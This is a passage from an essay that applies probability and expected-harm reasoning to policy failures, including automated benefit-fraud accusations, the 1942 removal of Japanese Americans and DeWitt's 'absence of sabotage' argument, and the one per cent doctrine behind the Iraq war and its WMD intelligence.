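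A refund does not undo all the harm done before it arrives. Claimants in the federal lawsuit said the accusations had led to evictions and bankruptcies. An appeals court let part of their case proceed, according to Midpage's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The officials had argued that later appeals were enough, but the court held that people had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property. In 2023 the same court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the particular procedures broke clearly established law, as Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains.

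Claimants did better in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts. STPP (2024), a technology policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports that a judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each. The approval came more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings.

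HMRC corrected its mistakes much faster than Michigan did. It resolved 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, and it repaid the money they had missed. Some families still went weeks without income they relied on, and many sent medical records and bank statements to prove that they lived at home.

HMRC apologised, accepted all the National Audit Office's recommendations and restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, includes ferry and rail journeys, and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic. Families have a month to reply before HMRC suspends any payment. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the family ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share changed considerably during the first rollout and may do so again as HMRC closes the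 rest. HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast over five years, and it has proposed searching a longer period of travel records to make up some of the difference.

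## The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942: treating the absence of sabotage as evidence

In February 1942 Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the US Army on the West Coast, argued that people of Japanese descent there were going to commit sabotage, and that the absence of any in the ten weeks since Japan attacked Pearl Harbor confirmed it. The benefit agencies reasoned similarly when they treated a claimant's silence as a sign of guilt, as they sometimes did. Over the following months, the government forced about 120,000 people from their homes and held them in camps. Nearly 70,000 of them were American citizens, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. Benefit fraud and illegal guns certainly existed, but officials didn't know whether there was any plot to commit sabotage.

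### What officials knew

Americans had reasons to be afraid. By the end of 1941 Japan had taken Guam, Wake Island and Hong Kong and landed troops in the Philippines. Many people also believed that a "fifth column" of secret sympathisers had helped Germany conquer Norway and western Europe. On 15 December the navy secretary, Frank Knox, returned from a short visit to Hawaii and told reporters that a fifth column had been very effective there. The claim was unfounded, according to *Personal Justice Denied*, the early-1980s report of the federal Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians. Knox did not repeat it in his official report, but West Coast newspapers had already put it in their headlines.

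The government had better information than this. Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman who gathered intelligence for President Franklin Roosevelt, reported on the West Coast in November 1941. He expected some sabotage, mostly by agents sent from Japan, but no uprising. Each naval district had 250 to 300 suspects, and giving a pro-Japanese speech at a banquet was enough to put someone on the list. Intelligence officers privately thought that 50 or 60 in each district were really dangerous. Most people of Japanese descent were farmers, fishermen or small businessmen, and few could get into a weapons factory.

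Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence had studied Japanese in Tokyo and helped break a spy ring in southern California. In his early 1942 report, *Japanese Question, Report on*, he estimated that less than 3% of the ethnic Japanese, or about 3,500 people nationwide, would act as saboteurs or agents. He thought that the most dangerous were already in custody or belonged to a few societies whose members the authorities largely knew. He recommended that boards from the army, the navy and the Justice Department review individual cases, and opposed any policy based on race.

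The FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, also thought that nobody had made the case for mass removal. He wrote on 3 February that the demand for it came mainly from public and political pressure. He had doubts about whether the Nisei, the American-born children of Japanese immigrants, would stay loyal if Japan invaded, and his offices in San Diego and Seattle strongly favoured removal. But the Justice Department was already arresting suspects under the Alien Enemies Act, which Trump would use in 2025. By 16 February it held 2,192 Japanese, 1,393 Germans and 264 Italians.

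Ringle said naval intelligence shared his views, but the navy chose not to challenge the army, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Ringle*. Some naval commanders wanted to go further than the army did at first. In January, the commanders for northern California and the Pacific Northwest asked for the exclusion of citizens who could not show they had cut all ties of allegiance to Japan.

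### How many people for each saboteur?

About 112,000 people of Japanese descent lived in the three Pacific states, which contained three naval districts. If each district had 50 or 60 dangerous people, the army removed more than 600 others for every dangerous person. Using Ringle's figure, it removed about 35 others for every dangerous person. In 1942, a House committee complained of uprooting "50 trustworthy persons to remove one dangerous individual".

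Even the largest of these ratios is far below the watch rule's 33,333. If Ringle was right and each person spent two years in a camp, innocent people lost about 70 years of freedom for each dangerous person removed. A successful attack on an aircraft factory might have done more harm than that. Someone who cared only about total harm could therefore have favoured mass removal if it had been the only way to stop the saboteurs.

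Ringle believed that dangerous people could be identified individually. Suppose investigators could find 90% of the 3,500 people he considered dangerous. Moving the entire ethnic Japanese population of the mainland, about 127,000 people, would then catch only another 350. For each of those, the army would have to move about 353 harmless people. That ratio would rise if investigators found more of the dangerous people themselves, which would further weaken the case for removing everyone.

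Ringle also warned that removal could create the danger it was meant to prevent. He thought it would turn thousands of loyal people against the United States and probably cause widespread sabotage and riots. That didn't happen, so he was too pessimistic about how people would react, though he was right to doubt the plot.

### DeWitt's argument

DeWitt at first opposed mass removal. On 26 December 1941 he told a colleague that "an American citizen, after all, is an American citizen" and that the authorities could separate the disloyal from the loyal. Army historian Stetson Conn's *The Decision To Evacuate the Japanese From the Pacific Coast* traces how DeWitt changed his mind as governors, congressmen and newspapers demanded action. On 24 January DeWitt said in a telephone call that the lack of any scattered attempts at sabotage was "ominous". It suggested to him that somebody was exercising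 control and that when sabotage came it would be on a mass scale.

He repeated the argument in his formal recommendation of 14 February, writing that the absence of sabotage was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". He also called the Japanese an "enemy race" and wrote that there were indications of an organised plot, but he did not describe these indications. Five days later Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone from areas it chose. The order did not mention Japanese Americans, though everyone involved knew it was meant for them.

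DeWitt's other supposed evidence was poor. He reported that spies were sending radio signals to submarines off the coast. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored broadcasts, found no such signals and said the army and navy had been mistaking each other's transmissions for Japanese ones. Hoover mocked the army for blaming saboteurs when cattle had damaged a power line by scratching their backs on the wires.

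In his final report on the removal, DeWitt also cited Japanese associations, trips to Japan, and homes and farms near sensitive sites. Like the tattoos on the gang checklist, these signs meant little without a comparison group. The political scientist Morton Grodzins pointed out that Italians in California had their own language schools, often visited Italy, and worked in fishing, which put many of them in even more strategic places on the coast. Few officials thought this showed that Italians were preparing sabotage, and the army never removed them as a group.

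### The averaging rule

DeWitt's argument has a mathematical fault as well. Before some evidence comes in, the probability of a claim must equal the average of the probabilities it could have afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If there is a plot, there will either be sabotage or not, so the chance of a plot is the sum of two parts:

P(plot) = P(plot and sabotage) + P(plot and no sabotage)

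The definition of conditional probability turns each part into a product:

P(plot) = P(sabotage) × P(plot given sabotage) + P(no sabotage) × P(plot given no sabotage)

The two weights, P(sabotage) and P(no sabotage), add up to one, so the right-hand side is a weighted average and must lie between the two numbers being averaged. So if sabotage would have raised the probability of a plot, the absence of sabotage must lower it.

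Suppose an officer first puts the chance of a plot at 20%. He puts the chance of sabotage within ten weeks at 60% if there is a plot and 5% if there isn't, because a lone fanatic might still act. In 1,000 imaginary cases, these estimates give the following results.

| | Sabotage | No sabotage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No plot | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
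| Chance of a plot | 75% | 9.5% | 20% |

An act of sabotage would raise the chance of a plot to 75%, while ten weeks without sabotage lower it to 9.5%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is the original 20% (0.16 × 75% + 0.84 × 9.5%).

Now suppose the officer insists that ten weeks without sabotage raise the chance of a plot to 23%. If he still gives sabotage a 16% chance, his estimates for the two outcomes will average to his original 20% only if sabotage would lower the chance of a plot to about 4%. But DeWitt would surely have treated sabotage as proof that he was right, so he could not consistently treat its absence as confirmation too.

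### A plot that waits

The absence of sabotage may still be weak evidence. A well-run ring might do nothing until it received a signal, so there would probably be no sabotage whether or not the ring existed. The table keeps the 20% starting point and the 5% chance of sabotage without a plot, and varies only how active the plotters would be.

| Chance of sabotage in ten weeks if there is a plot | Chance of a plot after ten quiet weeks |
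|---|---|
| 60% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 19.1% |
| 5% | 20% |

Saying that the absence of sabotage was weak evidence against a plot is different from saying, as DeWitt did, that it was evidence for one. An officer who believed the plotters were very patient could reasonably say that ten quiet weeks had hardly reassured him. Similarly, a failed search for hidden weapons shows little if the searchers were unlikely to find them.

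He made a better version of the argument in his January telephone call. He seems to have expected a few scattered attacks by disloyal individuals, and to have thought that only discipline could explain their absence. This expectation was not foolish, since Munson had also predicted some sabotage. Testing the argument requires separating the possibility of a disciplined plot from the possibility of disloyal people acting alone. The starting figures here are invented.

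| Possibility | Chance beforehand | Chance of ten quiet weeks if it is true | Chance after ten quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disciplined plot, waiting for a signal | 10% | 98% | 12.6% |
| Disloyal individuals acting alone | 30% | 30% | 11.6% |
| Nobody willing to commit sabotage | 60% | 98% | 75.8% |

The quiet weeks make the second possibility much less likely, so the chance of a disciplined plot rises slightly. But the chance that nobody is willing to commit sabotage rises by the same proportion, and the total chance of danger falls from 40% to about 24%. DeWitt noticed that discipline would explain the quiet, but loyalty would explain it just as well and was more likely to begin with.

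Weak evidence of this kind can build up. If sabotage would occur in 20% of ten-week periods with a plot and 5% without one, and the chance of a plot starts at 20%, a single quiet period lowers that chance only to 17.4%. Five quiet periods in a row, or about a year, lower it to 9.6% if the periods are independent. The army could not learn from a quiet year on the West Coast, because it had removed the people it suspected.

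### Hawaii

In Hawaii, most people of Japanese descent stayed, although the islands were much closer to the fighting than the mainland was. They numbered about 158,000, more than a third of the population, and the authorities detained fewer than 2,000 of them during the war. No sabotage by the rest was proved.

The attack on Pearl Harbor also directly tested the idea that a plot was waiting for a signal. Saboteurs in Hawaii could hardly have had a better moment to act, yet the army commander and the FBI's head agent in Honolulu both reported no significant sabotage. As Munson put it, "an attack is the proof of the pudding". If a waiting ring had an 80% chance of striking during the attack, the lack of sabotage divided the odds that one existed in Hawaii by five. The evidence from Hawaii was less informative about California, where a ring might have had different orders, but DeWitt could have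 learned of it before he made his recommendation.

Hawaii also provides a check on Ringle's estimate. If 3% of its ethnic Japanese had been dangerous, that would have been about 4,700 people, and at least 2,700 of them would have remained free. The lack of sabotage suggests that 3% was too high, or that most of these people would have acted only during an invasion.

The comparison has limits. Hawaii was under martial law until October 1944, with curfews, military courts and compulsory fingerprinting, which may have discouraged saboteurs. Japan never invaded, so nobody learned what people would have done if it had. Robert Shivers, the FBI's agent in Honolulu, thought that 95% of the Japanese citizens there would have welcomed an invasion and helped it if they could. In one alarming incident in December 1941, a Japanese pilot crashed on the small island of Niihau, and a Hawaiian-born man of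 Japanese descent helped him seize weapons and take hostages.

Even so, the army protected Hawaii without removing the Japanese Americans who made up a third of its people. Their loyalty was only part of the reason. The islands depended on their labour, ships were scarce, and the local commander, General Delos Emmons, resisted pressure from Washington to remove them. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, later wrote that California was different because powerful groups there wanted to keep all Japanese out permanently. Some of these groups had an obvious motive, and one, a vegetable growers' association, said openly that white farmers wanted the land.

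### The defenders' case

The most serious evidence cited by defenders of the removal comes from MAGIC, the American programme that decoded Japanese diplomatic cables. In January 1941 the Japanese government told its diplomats to recruit informants in the United States, including Japanese residents and their American-born children (Nisei). That May the Japanese consulate in Los Angeles reported that it had contacts among Nisei working in aircraft factories. David Lowman, a former official of the National Security Agency, and the columnist Michelle Malkin have argued that these cables gave Roosevelt's government good reason to fear a spy network.

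The cables do make it more likely that Japan had some Nisei agents. Critics such as the historian Greg Robinson and the legal scholar Eric Muller reply that the cables show what Tokyo wanted and what one consulate claimed, not how many people agreed to spy. In its January instructions, Tokyo also recommended recruiting people who weren't Japanese, and warned that using ethnic Japanese could expose them to persecution. Consistent with this, the commission reported that most of the few people convicted on the mainland as illegal agents of Japan were not ethnic Japanese.

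Robinson and Muller also point out that no surviving record shows that the cables led to the removal. Malkin answers that officials had to keep MAGIC secret and so would not have mentioned it. Her answer is fair. By the averaging rule, if officials would have left the cables out of their papers whether or not the cables led to the removal, the omission is little evidence against her theory. But it is no evidence for her theory either, and the papers contain other reasons for the removal, such as DeWitt's views on race.

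Defenders also say there was no time to hold hearings for more than 100,000 people when Japan might raid the coast at any moment. The danger of a raid was real, but on 4 February Brigadier General Mark Clark told senators that the chance of an invasion was nil, according to Conn. Justice Frank Murphy of the Supreme Court later noted that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months early in the war. The tribunals released about 64,000 of them from all special restrictions and interned 2,000. At that rate, hearings for 112,000 people would have taken about nine months, or less if children were left out. The removal took about as long. In *Retention of Japanese Evacuees in War Relocation Projects*, DeWitt (1942) expected to finish transferring people to the permanent camps by 1 November.

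Britain's example only partly supports Murphy's argument, because it interned many thousands more people in the summer of 1940, when it feared invasion. But DeWitt wrote in the first version of his final report that lack of time was not the problem, and that it was impossible to tell the loyal from the disloyal. The War Department had him change the passage and destroyed copies of the original, but a researcher found a surviving copy in the early 1980s.

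The army's behaviour also casts doubt on how urgent it thought the danger was. At first it let people move inland and live wherever they chose. The commission observed that the interior also had dams, power lines and war industries, so a dangerous person would have remained dangerous there.

McCloy and his superior, Henry Stimson, later said that removal had protected Japanese Americans from violence, which included five murders and 25 other major crimes reported between Pearl Harbor and 15 February. But in 1943 McCloy had told DeWitt that keeping the peace was a job for the civil authorities, and it is hard to see why protecting the victims required detaining them for years.

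The defenders' best case is for a more limited policy. The War Relocation Authority, the agency that ran the camps, concluded after the war that removing selected people from the coast would have been justified and practical in the spring of 1942, because a small minority might have been unreliable in a crisis. It found that removing everyone was never justified. Ringle had recommended something similar at the time.

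### Punishing a group to catch one culprit

Economists have a different argument for punishing a group that contains innocent people. In Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, deterrence depends on the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Becker assumed that the police punish either the real offender or nobody. In a more recent version, the police know that the culprit is in a particular group and choose how many suspects to punish.

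Suppose one of 200 protesters breaks a window worth $500. The police know the culprit is one of them, but finding out which one would be expensive. Each of the following policies gives the culprit an expected fine of $500.

| People fined, chosen at random | Fine for each | Chance that the culprit pays | Innocent people fined, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $500 | 100% | 199 |
| 50 | $2,000 | 25% | 49.75 |
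| 1 | $100,000 | 0.5% | 0.995 |

If a fine costs society nothing and nobody counts the harm to innocent people, the police have no reason to investigate, because fining everyone deters the next vandal just as well. They may even have to fine everyone if few protesters could pay $100,000. The theory is meant to explain why officials are tempted to punish groups, not to recommend that they do so.

The answer changes once punishment has drawbacks, such as filling prison places or making innocent people suffer. It then makes sense to spend money on narrowing the group and to punish fewer people more severely. Officials should punish only one person if the law allows a severe enough penalty. Otherwise, punishing several may still deter best, but each additional innocent person punished is a reason against it.

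American law allows something like this in small groups. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police had found cocaine and a roll of cash in a car carrying three men. An officer warned that he would arrest all three unless one admitted owning the drugs. Nobody did, so he arrested them all, and one confessed later that day. The Supreme Court upheld the arrests, reasoning that people in a small car are often engaged in something together. In an earlier case, it had ruled that police could not search every customer in a tavern just because they suspected the barman of selling drugs. The men in the car faced only arrest, and the police released the other two after the confession.

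In 1942 almost none of the conditions for this argument held. Nobody had committed a crime, so there was no culprit to find. There was also no guarantee that a future saboteur would come from the group, since Japan had often employed white Americans as spies. The group had 112,000 members rather than three. The punishment was years in a camp, one of the most harmful options available to officials. Investigation was easy by comparison, because Ringle and the FBI already had many of the names.

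Removal could not deter anyone either. The protesters are punished only if somebody breaks a window, but the army removed Japanese Americans even though nobody had committed sabotage, so they gained nothing by obeying the law. A defender can answer that the army aimed to keep saboteurs away from factories rather than to deter them. That aim is coherent, but it again raises the question of how many harmless people the army should move for each saboteur.

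The theory also explains how officials can choose far too large a group to punish. If they ignore the harm to a minority they dislike or distrust, punishing all of its members seems to have almost no downside. Congressman Leland Ford of Los Angeles went further and counted the harm as a benefit, arguing that a patriotic Japanese American should be willing to enter a concentration camp as his contribution to the war.

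### Korematsu and the commission

Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, refused to leave his home area, and a court convicted him of violating the army's order. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three in December 1944. The majority largely accepted the army's judgement that removal was necessary, without closely examining the evidence.

The government's lawyers knew that some of this evidence was false. Edward Ennis, who ran the Justice Department's enemy alien unit, told a colleague that DeWitt's final report contained "numerous false statements", including the claim about radio signals to submarines. He advised the government not to cite the report to justify the removal. The government's brief in Korematsu's case relied on the report only in part, but it omitted the fact that other agencies had disproved the radio signal claim.

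Congress set up the federal commission in 1980, and it heard more than 750 witnesses. In its 1983 report, the commission found that military necessity had not justified the removal and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In 1988 Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each survivor. By then, Earl Warren had expressed deep regret for the removal, as Richard Higgins recounts in a history of the camps. Warren had pressed for it as California's attorney general before he became chief justice of the United States.

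In November 1983 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, overturned Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence from the courts. She could not overturn the Supreme Court's decision, which remained a precedent. In 2018, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the majority opinion that the Korematsu decision had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the majority was repeating the mistake by accepting a claim about national security without examining the reasons for it.

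## The Iraq war and the one per cent doctrine: acting on a small chance of catastrophe

In November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, CIA director George Tenet told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". The journalist Ron Suskind, who reported the remark, called this reasoning the one per cent doctrine, and he reads the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Unlike General DeWitt's claim in 1942 that sabotage was coming, Cheney's argument did not require officials to think an attack was likely, as long as it would be terrible enough.

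### From Kandahar to Baghdad

The scientists' meeting took place around a campfire in Kandahar, according to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*. Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event". He didn't claim to have measured the 1%, but he had some evidence for his worry. Very few nuclear scientists ever meet the leader of a terrorist group, so the meeting was much stronger evidence of a plot than a glance at a watch would be. The government could also respond mildly, for example by asking Pakistan to question the scientists or by tracing their money and travel.

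Suskind argues in *The One Percent Doctrine* that the same thinking drove the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* describes the doctrine as making "mere suspicion" the standard for action. Some officials may have thought this way, but the government's public case for the war was different. US intelligence agencies had told the government with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and acting on a threat that seems nearly certain doesn't require a special doctrine.

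The doctrine is more relevant to the next step in the argument, that the weapons could lead to an attack on the United States. The agencies had low confidence in their judgements about whether Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, would attack American territory or share weapons with al-Qaeda. If the chance that he had weapons was 90%, and the chance that he would then give one to terrorists was 1%, the chance of a handover was 0.9%. Officials could therefore be almost sure that he had weapons and still be acting on a small chance that terrorists would get one.

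### Why not wait for proof?

Cheney said that the response should not depend on "a preponderance of evidence", meaning evidence that makes a claim more likely than not. He was right that this would be a poor standard for nuclear terrorism. A government that followed it would ignore a 40% chance that a city would be destroyed. A detective who waits for better evidence can usually still make an arrest later, but a government may not get clear proof of a nuclear plot until the bomb explodes.

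Officials also had reason to distrust reassuring intelligence. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* describes how the agencies discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far larger than any of them had thought. President George W. Bush set up this commission to find out why the agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Waiting can also remove the chance to act, because a country that obtains a nuclear weapon can use it to deter an invasion.

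The action threshold supports part of this argument. If missing a real threat is more than 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, acting on a 1% probability does less expected harm than waiting. A nuclear explosion is easily 99 times as bad as questioning an innocent scientist. Whether it is 99 times as bad as a war depends on the size of both. The doctrine's weakness is therefore that it sets the same threshold for every response, from a telephone call to an invasion.

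### Probability, harm and the share of risk removed

To choose between responses, a government has to compare what each would achieve with the harm it would do. Let p be the probability of an attack if the government does nothing, H the harm the attack would do, r the share of the risk that the policy removes, and C the expected harm from the policy itself. The policy does more good than harm if

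p × H × r > C

Treating a 1% chance as a certainty replaces p = 0.01 with p = 1. This makes the benefit on the left look 100 times as large but leaves C unchanged, because an invasion kills people whether or not the weapons exist.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 500,000 people, and the government can respond in three ways. The figures are invented.

| Response | Share of risk removed | Deaths it causes | Net lives saved, on average | Net lives saved if 1% counts as certainty |
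|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning and surveillance | 50% | 0 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| A raid on a suspected laboratory | 70% | 100 | 3,400 | 349,900 |
| An invasion | 90% | 50,000 | −45,500 | 400,000 |

At the true probability of 1%, the raid is best and the invasion is a disaster. Compared with the raid, the invasion saves another 1,000 lives on average by removing a further 20% of the risk, but it causes 49,900 more deaths. If officials treat the 1% as a certainty, the invasion looks best.

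The mistake is easier to see over many decisions. If a government faced 100 separate threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, an average of one would be real, and there is a 37% chance that none would be. If the government responded to each with the invasion in the table, it would kill five million people and prevent an average of 450,000 deaths.

Officials need an estimate of p, however rough, to choose how to respond to a threat. This is true even if, as a defender can say, Cheney never meant the doctrine as arithmetic and only wanted officials to respond urgently to dangers they would once have dismissed. That aim is sensible, since a 1% chance of losing a city deserves a great deal of attention, but officials can't use it to choose between responses.

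They also need to compare each policy with the best alternative to it. If inspections would remove 80% of the risk from Iraq's weapons, an invasion could remove at most the other 20%. Crediting the invasion with removing all the risk would make its benefit look five times as large as it is.

### What the agencies believed in 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies set out their joint views in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They thought Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. They also thought it had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and about an even chance of having a smallpox weapon. Most of them thought it had restarted its nuclear programme but would probably not have a bomb until 2007 to 2009 unless it got the material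 for one abroad.

In the same document they admitted that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. It thought Iraq wanted a bomb but did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full programme.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign policy research organisation, found that assessments before 2002 were generally cautious and accurate, and that the October estimate was a dramatic shift. In 1997, for example, analysts wrote that there was no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work.

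The main nuclear evidence was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. If Iraq had only wanted rockets, it would have bought exactly these tubes. Experts at the Energy Department thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges, so if anything their design was evidence against a nuclear purpose. The majority had asked whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but it would have been more useful to ask how much more likely Iraq was to buy them if it had a nuclear programme than if it didn't.

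Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts dismissed this as a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had made their theory almost impossible to disprove, because they interpreted both supporting and contradictory facts as signs of a hidden programme. DeWitt had made the same mistake when he treated the absence of sabotage as confirmation of a plot.

Almost all the information about the mobile laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings could also make one source look like several, because repeated articles on a subject seemed to confirm one another even when they relied on the same report. Officers who used the gang checklist could make a similar error by counting a man's taste in music three times.

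The commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq at first, because Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about them and obstructed earlier inspectors. But analysts then came to presume that Iraq had weapons, and began to demand evidence that it did not. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed their judgements.

### "Unaccounted for"

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. By 14 February 2003 they had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at more than 300 sites. Their head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, reported in his *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that they had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. They also found that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly further than the UN allowed, and Iraq began destroying its stock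 in March.

About 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were still missing from Iraq's records. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," Blix said, but he added that the possibility could not be excluded. There would be no proof of destruction if Iraq had hidden the chemicals, or if it had destroyed them in 1991 without keeping good records. A gap that is about equally likely in both cases has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it does little to show which case is true.

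The Security Council had placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to hand over any banned weapons or show convincingly that it had destroyed them. That was a reasonable demand of a government that had deceived inspectors for years. But a country can fail to prove its innocence because its records are poor, so Iraq's failure was a better reason for more inspections than for believing that the weapons existed.

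On 7 March Blix told the Council in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) that his teams had found no underground facilities for chemical or biological weapons and no evidence of banned work in mobile laboratories. He thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months rather than weeks or years.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, was more definite. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, it had found no plausible sign of a revived weapons programme, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. It concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that documents describing a uranium sale from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

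### Two empty searches

Bayes' rule can show how much a failed search should lower the chance that weapons exist. Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks a search would find them 80% of the time if they were there. In 100 such cases, Iraq has weapons in 90. The search finds them in 72 and misses them in 18. It also finds nothing in the 10 cases without weapons, which makes 28 failed searches in total. Iraq has weapons in 18 of those 28, so after a failed search the official should be about 64% sure.

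A second, independent search would miss the weapons in 3.6 of the 18 cases. If it found nothing, Iraq would have weapons in 3.6 of the remaining 13.6 cases, or about 26%. A third empty search would reduce the chance to about 7%. After two good searches that found nothing, even an official who began almost certain should therefore think the weapons probably don't exist.

The result is very sensitive to the quality of the search.

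| Chance that a search finds existing weapons | After one empty search | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 26% |
| 50% | 82% | 69% |
| 20% | 88% | 85% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 89% |

Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme from foreign intelligence agencies before 1991, so analysts had good reason to doubt that inspectors would find everything. They could have argued that the inspections had barely changed the odds that the weapons existed, but under the averaging rule that DeWitt broke, finding nothing could not have raised those odds.

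A second problem is that repeated searches may fail for the same reason. Suppose any weapons are equally likely to be in ordinary depots, where each search has an 80% chance of finding them, or in a secret bunker that inspectors will never find. The first empty search lowers the chance that Iraq has weapons from 90% to 84%, and the second lowers it only to 82%. Further searches of the depots can never bring it below about 82%, since they provide no evidence about the bunker. To learn more, inspectors have to try something different, such as private interviews with scientists or radar that can detect underground rooms. Blix's teams tried both, although only ten of the 38 people they had asked for private interviews by 7 March accepted the inspectors' terms.

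For the same reason, Blix's 400 inspections were not 400 separate tests of whether Iraq had weapons, because most covered different places. If Iraq had kept weapons at five of 1,000 plausible sites and inspectors had visited 300 at random, they would have had about a 17% chance of missing all five. If it had kept everything at one site, the chance of missing it would have been 70%. The inspections were therefore better evidence against the large, active programme described in the October estimate than against a few forgotten shells.

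### What the Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,200 American and British experts, searched for the weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the group and advised the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), published its findings (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that Iraq had made any since, though it did find a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It found no stocks of biological weapons and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

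According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the group's findings, Saddam still wanted to rebuild such weapons once the UN lifted its economic sanctions, which were already weakening. The group thought Iraq could have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Supporters of the war can therefore say that it removed a danger that was likely to grow. This is a better argument than the one about existing stockpiles, but because the danger lay in the future, governments could still have responded to it with other measures. According to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix later argued that an effective presence of inspectors would deter Iraq from starting new programmes.

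The agencies had underestimated another explanation for Saddam's behaviour. He told interrogators that, to deter Iran, he had left it unclear whether he had weapons, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). A ruler who is bluffing will be evasive with inspectors, as will one who is hiding weapons, so his evasiveness was weaker evidence than it seemed.

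RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004) reports that on the day the findings came out, Bush defended the invasion by pointing to the danger from terrorists after September 2001. It also reports that Duelfer told senators he could not definitively rule out hidden stocks, but judged that they did not exist. No search of a country the size of Iraq could have excluded every hiding place. By then the weapons were little more than a possibility, because investigators had checked the evidence for them and found other explanations.

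### The number of deaths

In *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (2024), the economist Michael Spagat compared the main estimates of violent deaths. His best figure for the first 20 years is about 200,000 civilians and combatants. He thinks this might be 20% too high or, at a stretch, half the true number. He rejected three surveys with far higher totals because of serious flaws in how researchers carried them out.

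Wars also kill people indirectly, for example by disrupting hospitals and water supplies. Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013) surveyed 2,000 households for *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* and compared death rates before and after the invasion. They estimated about 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with a 95% uncertainty range from 48,000 to 751,000. They raised this to 461,000 to allow for families who had left the country, although the adjustment treats every death in those families as a result of the war. *Blood and Treasure*, from the Costs of War project at Brown University, gives a total of 550,000 to 580,000 people killed in Iraq and Syria combined.

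If C is 200,000 deaths and the chance of an attack was 1%, the attack would have had to kill at least 20 million people to justify the invasion, even if invading removed the whole risk. That is far more than a single nuclear bomb would be likely to kill. Someone who treated the 1% chance as a certainty would have set the threshold at only 200,000 deaths.

This comparison is unfair to the war's planners in some ways. They did not know how many people would die, and someone who expected 10,000 deaths would have needed to prevent an attack that killed one million. Iraqis caused many of the deaths, in fighting that continued for years. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from removing a dictator who had used chemical weapons on his own people. But long civil conflict was a foreseeable risk of overthrowing a government, and an honest estimate of C would have included it. A planner who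 saw a 90% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 200,000 should have set C at 29,000, the weighted average.

### Pascal's mugging

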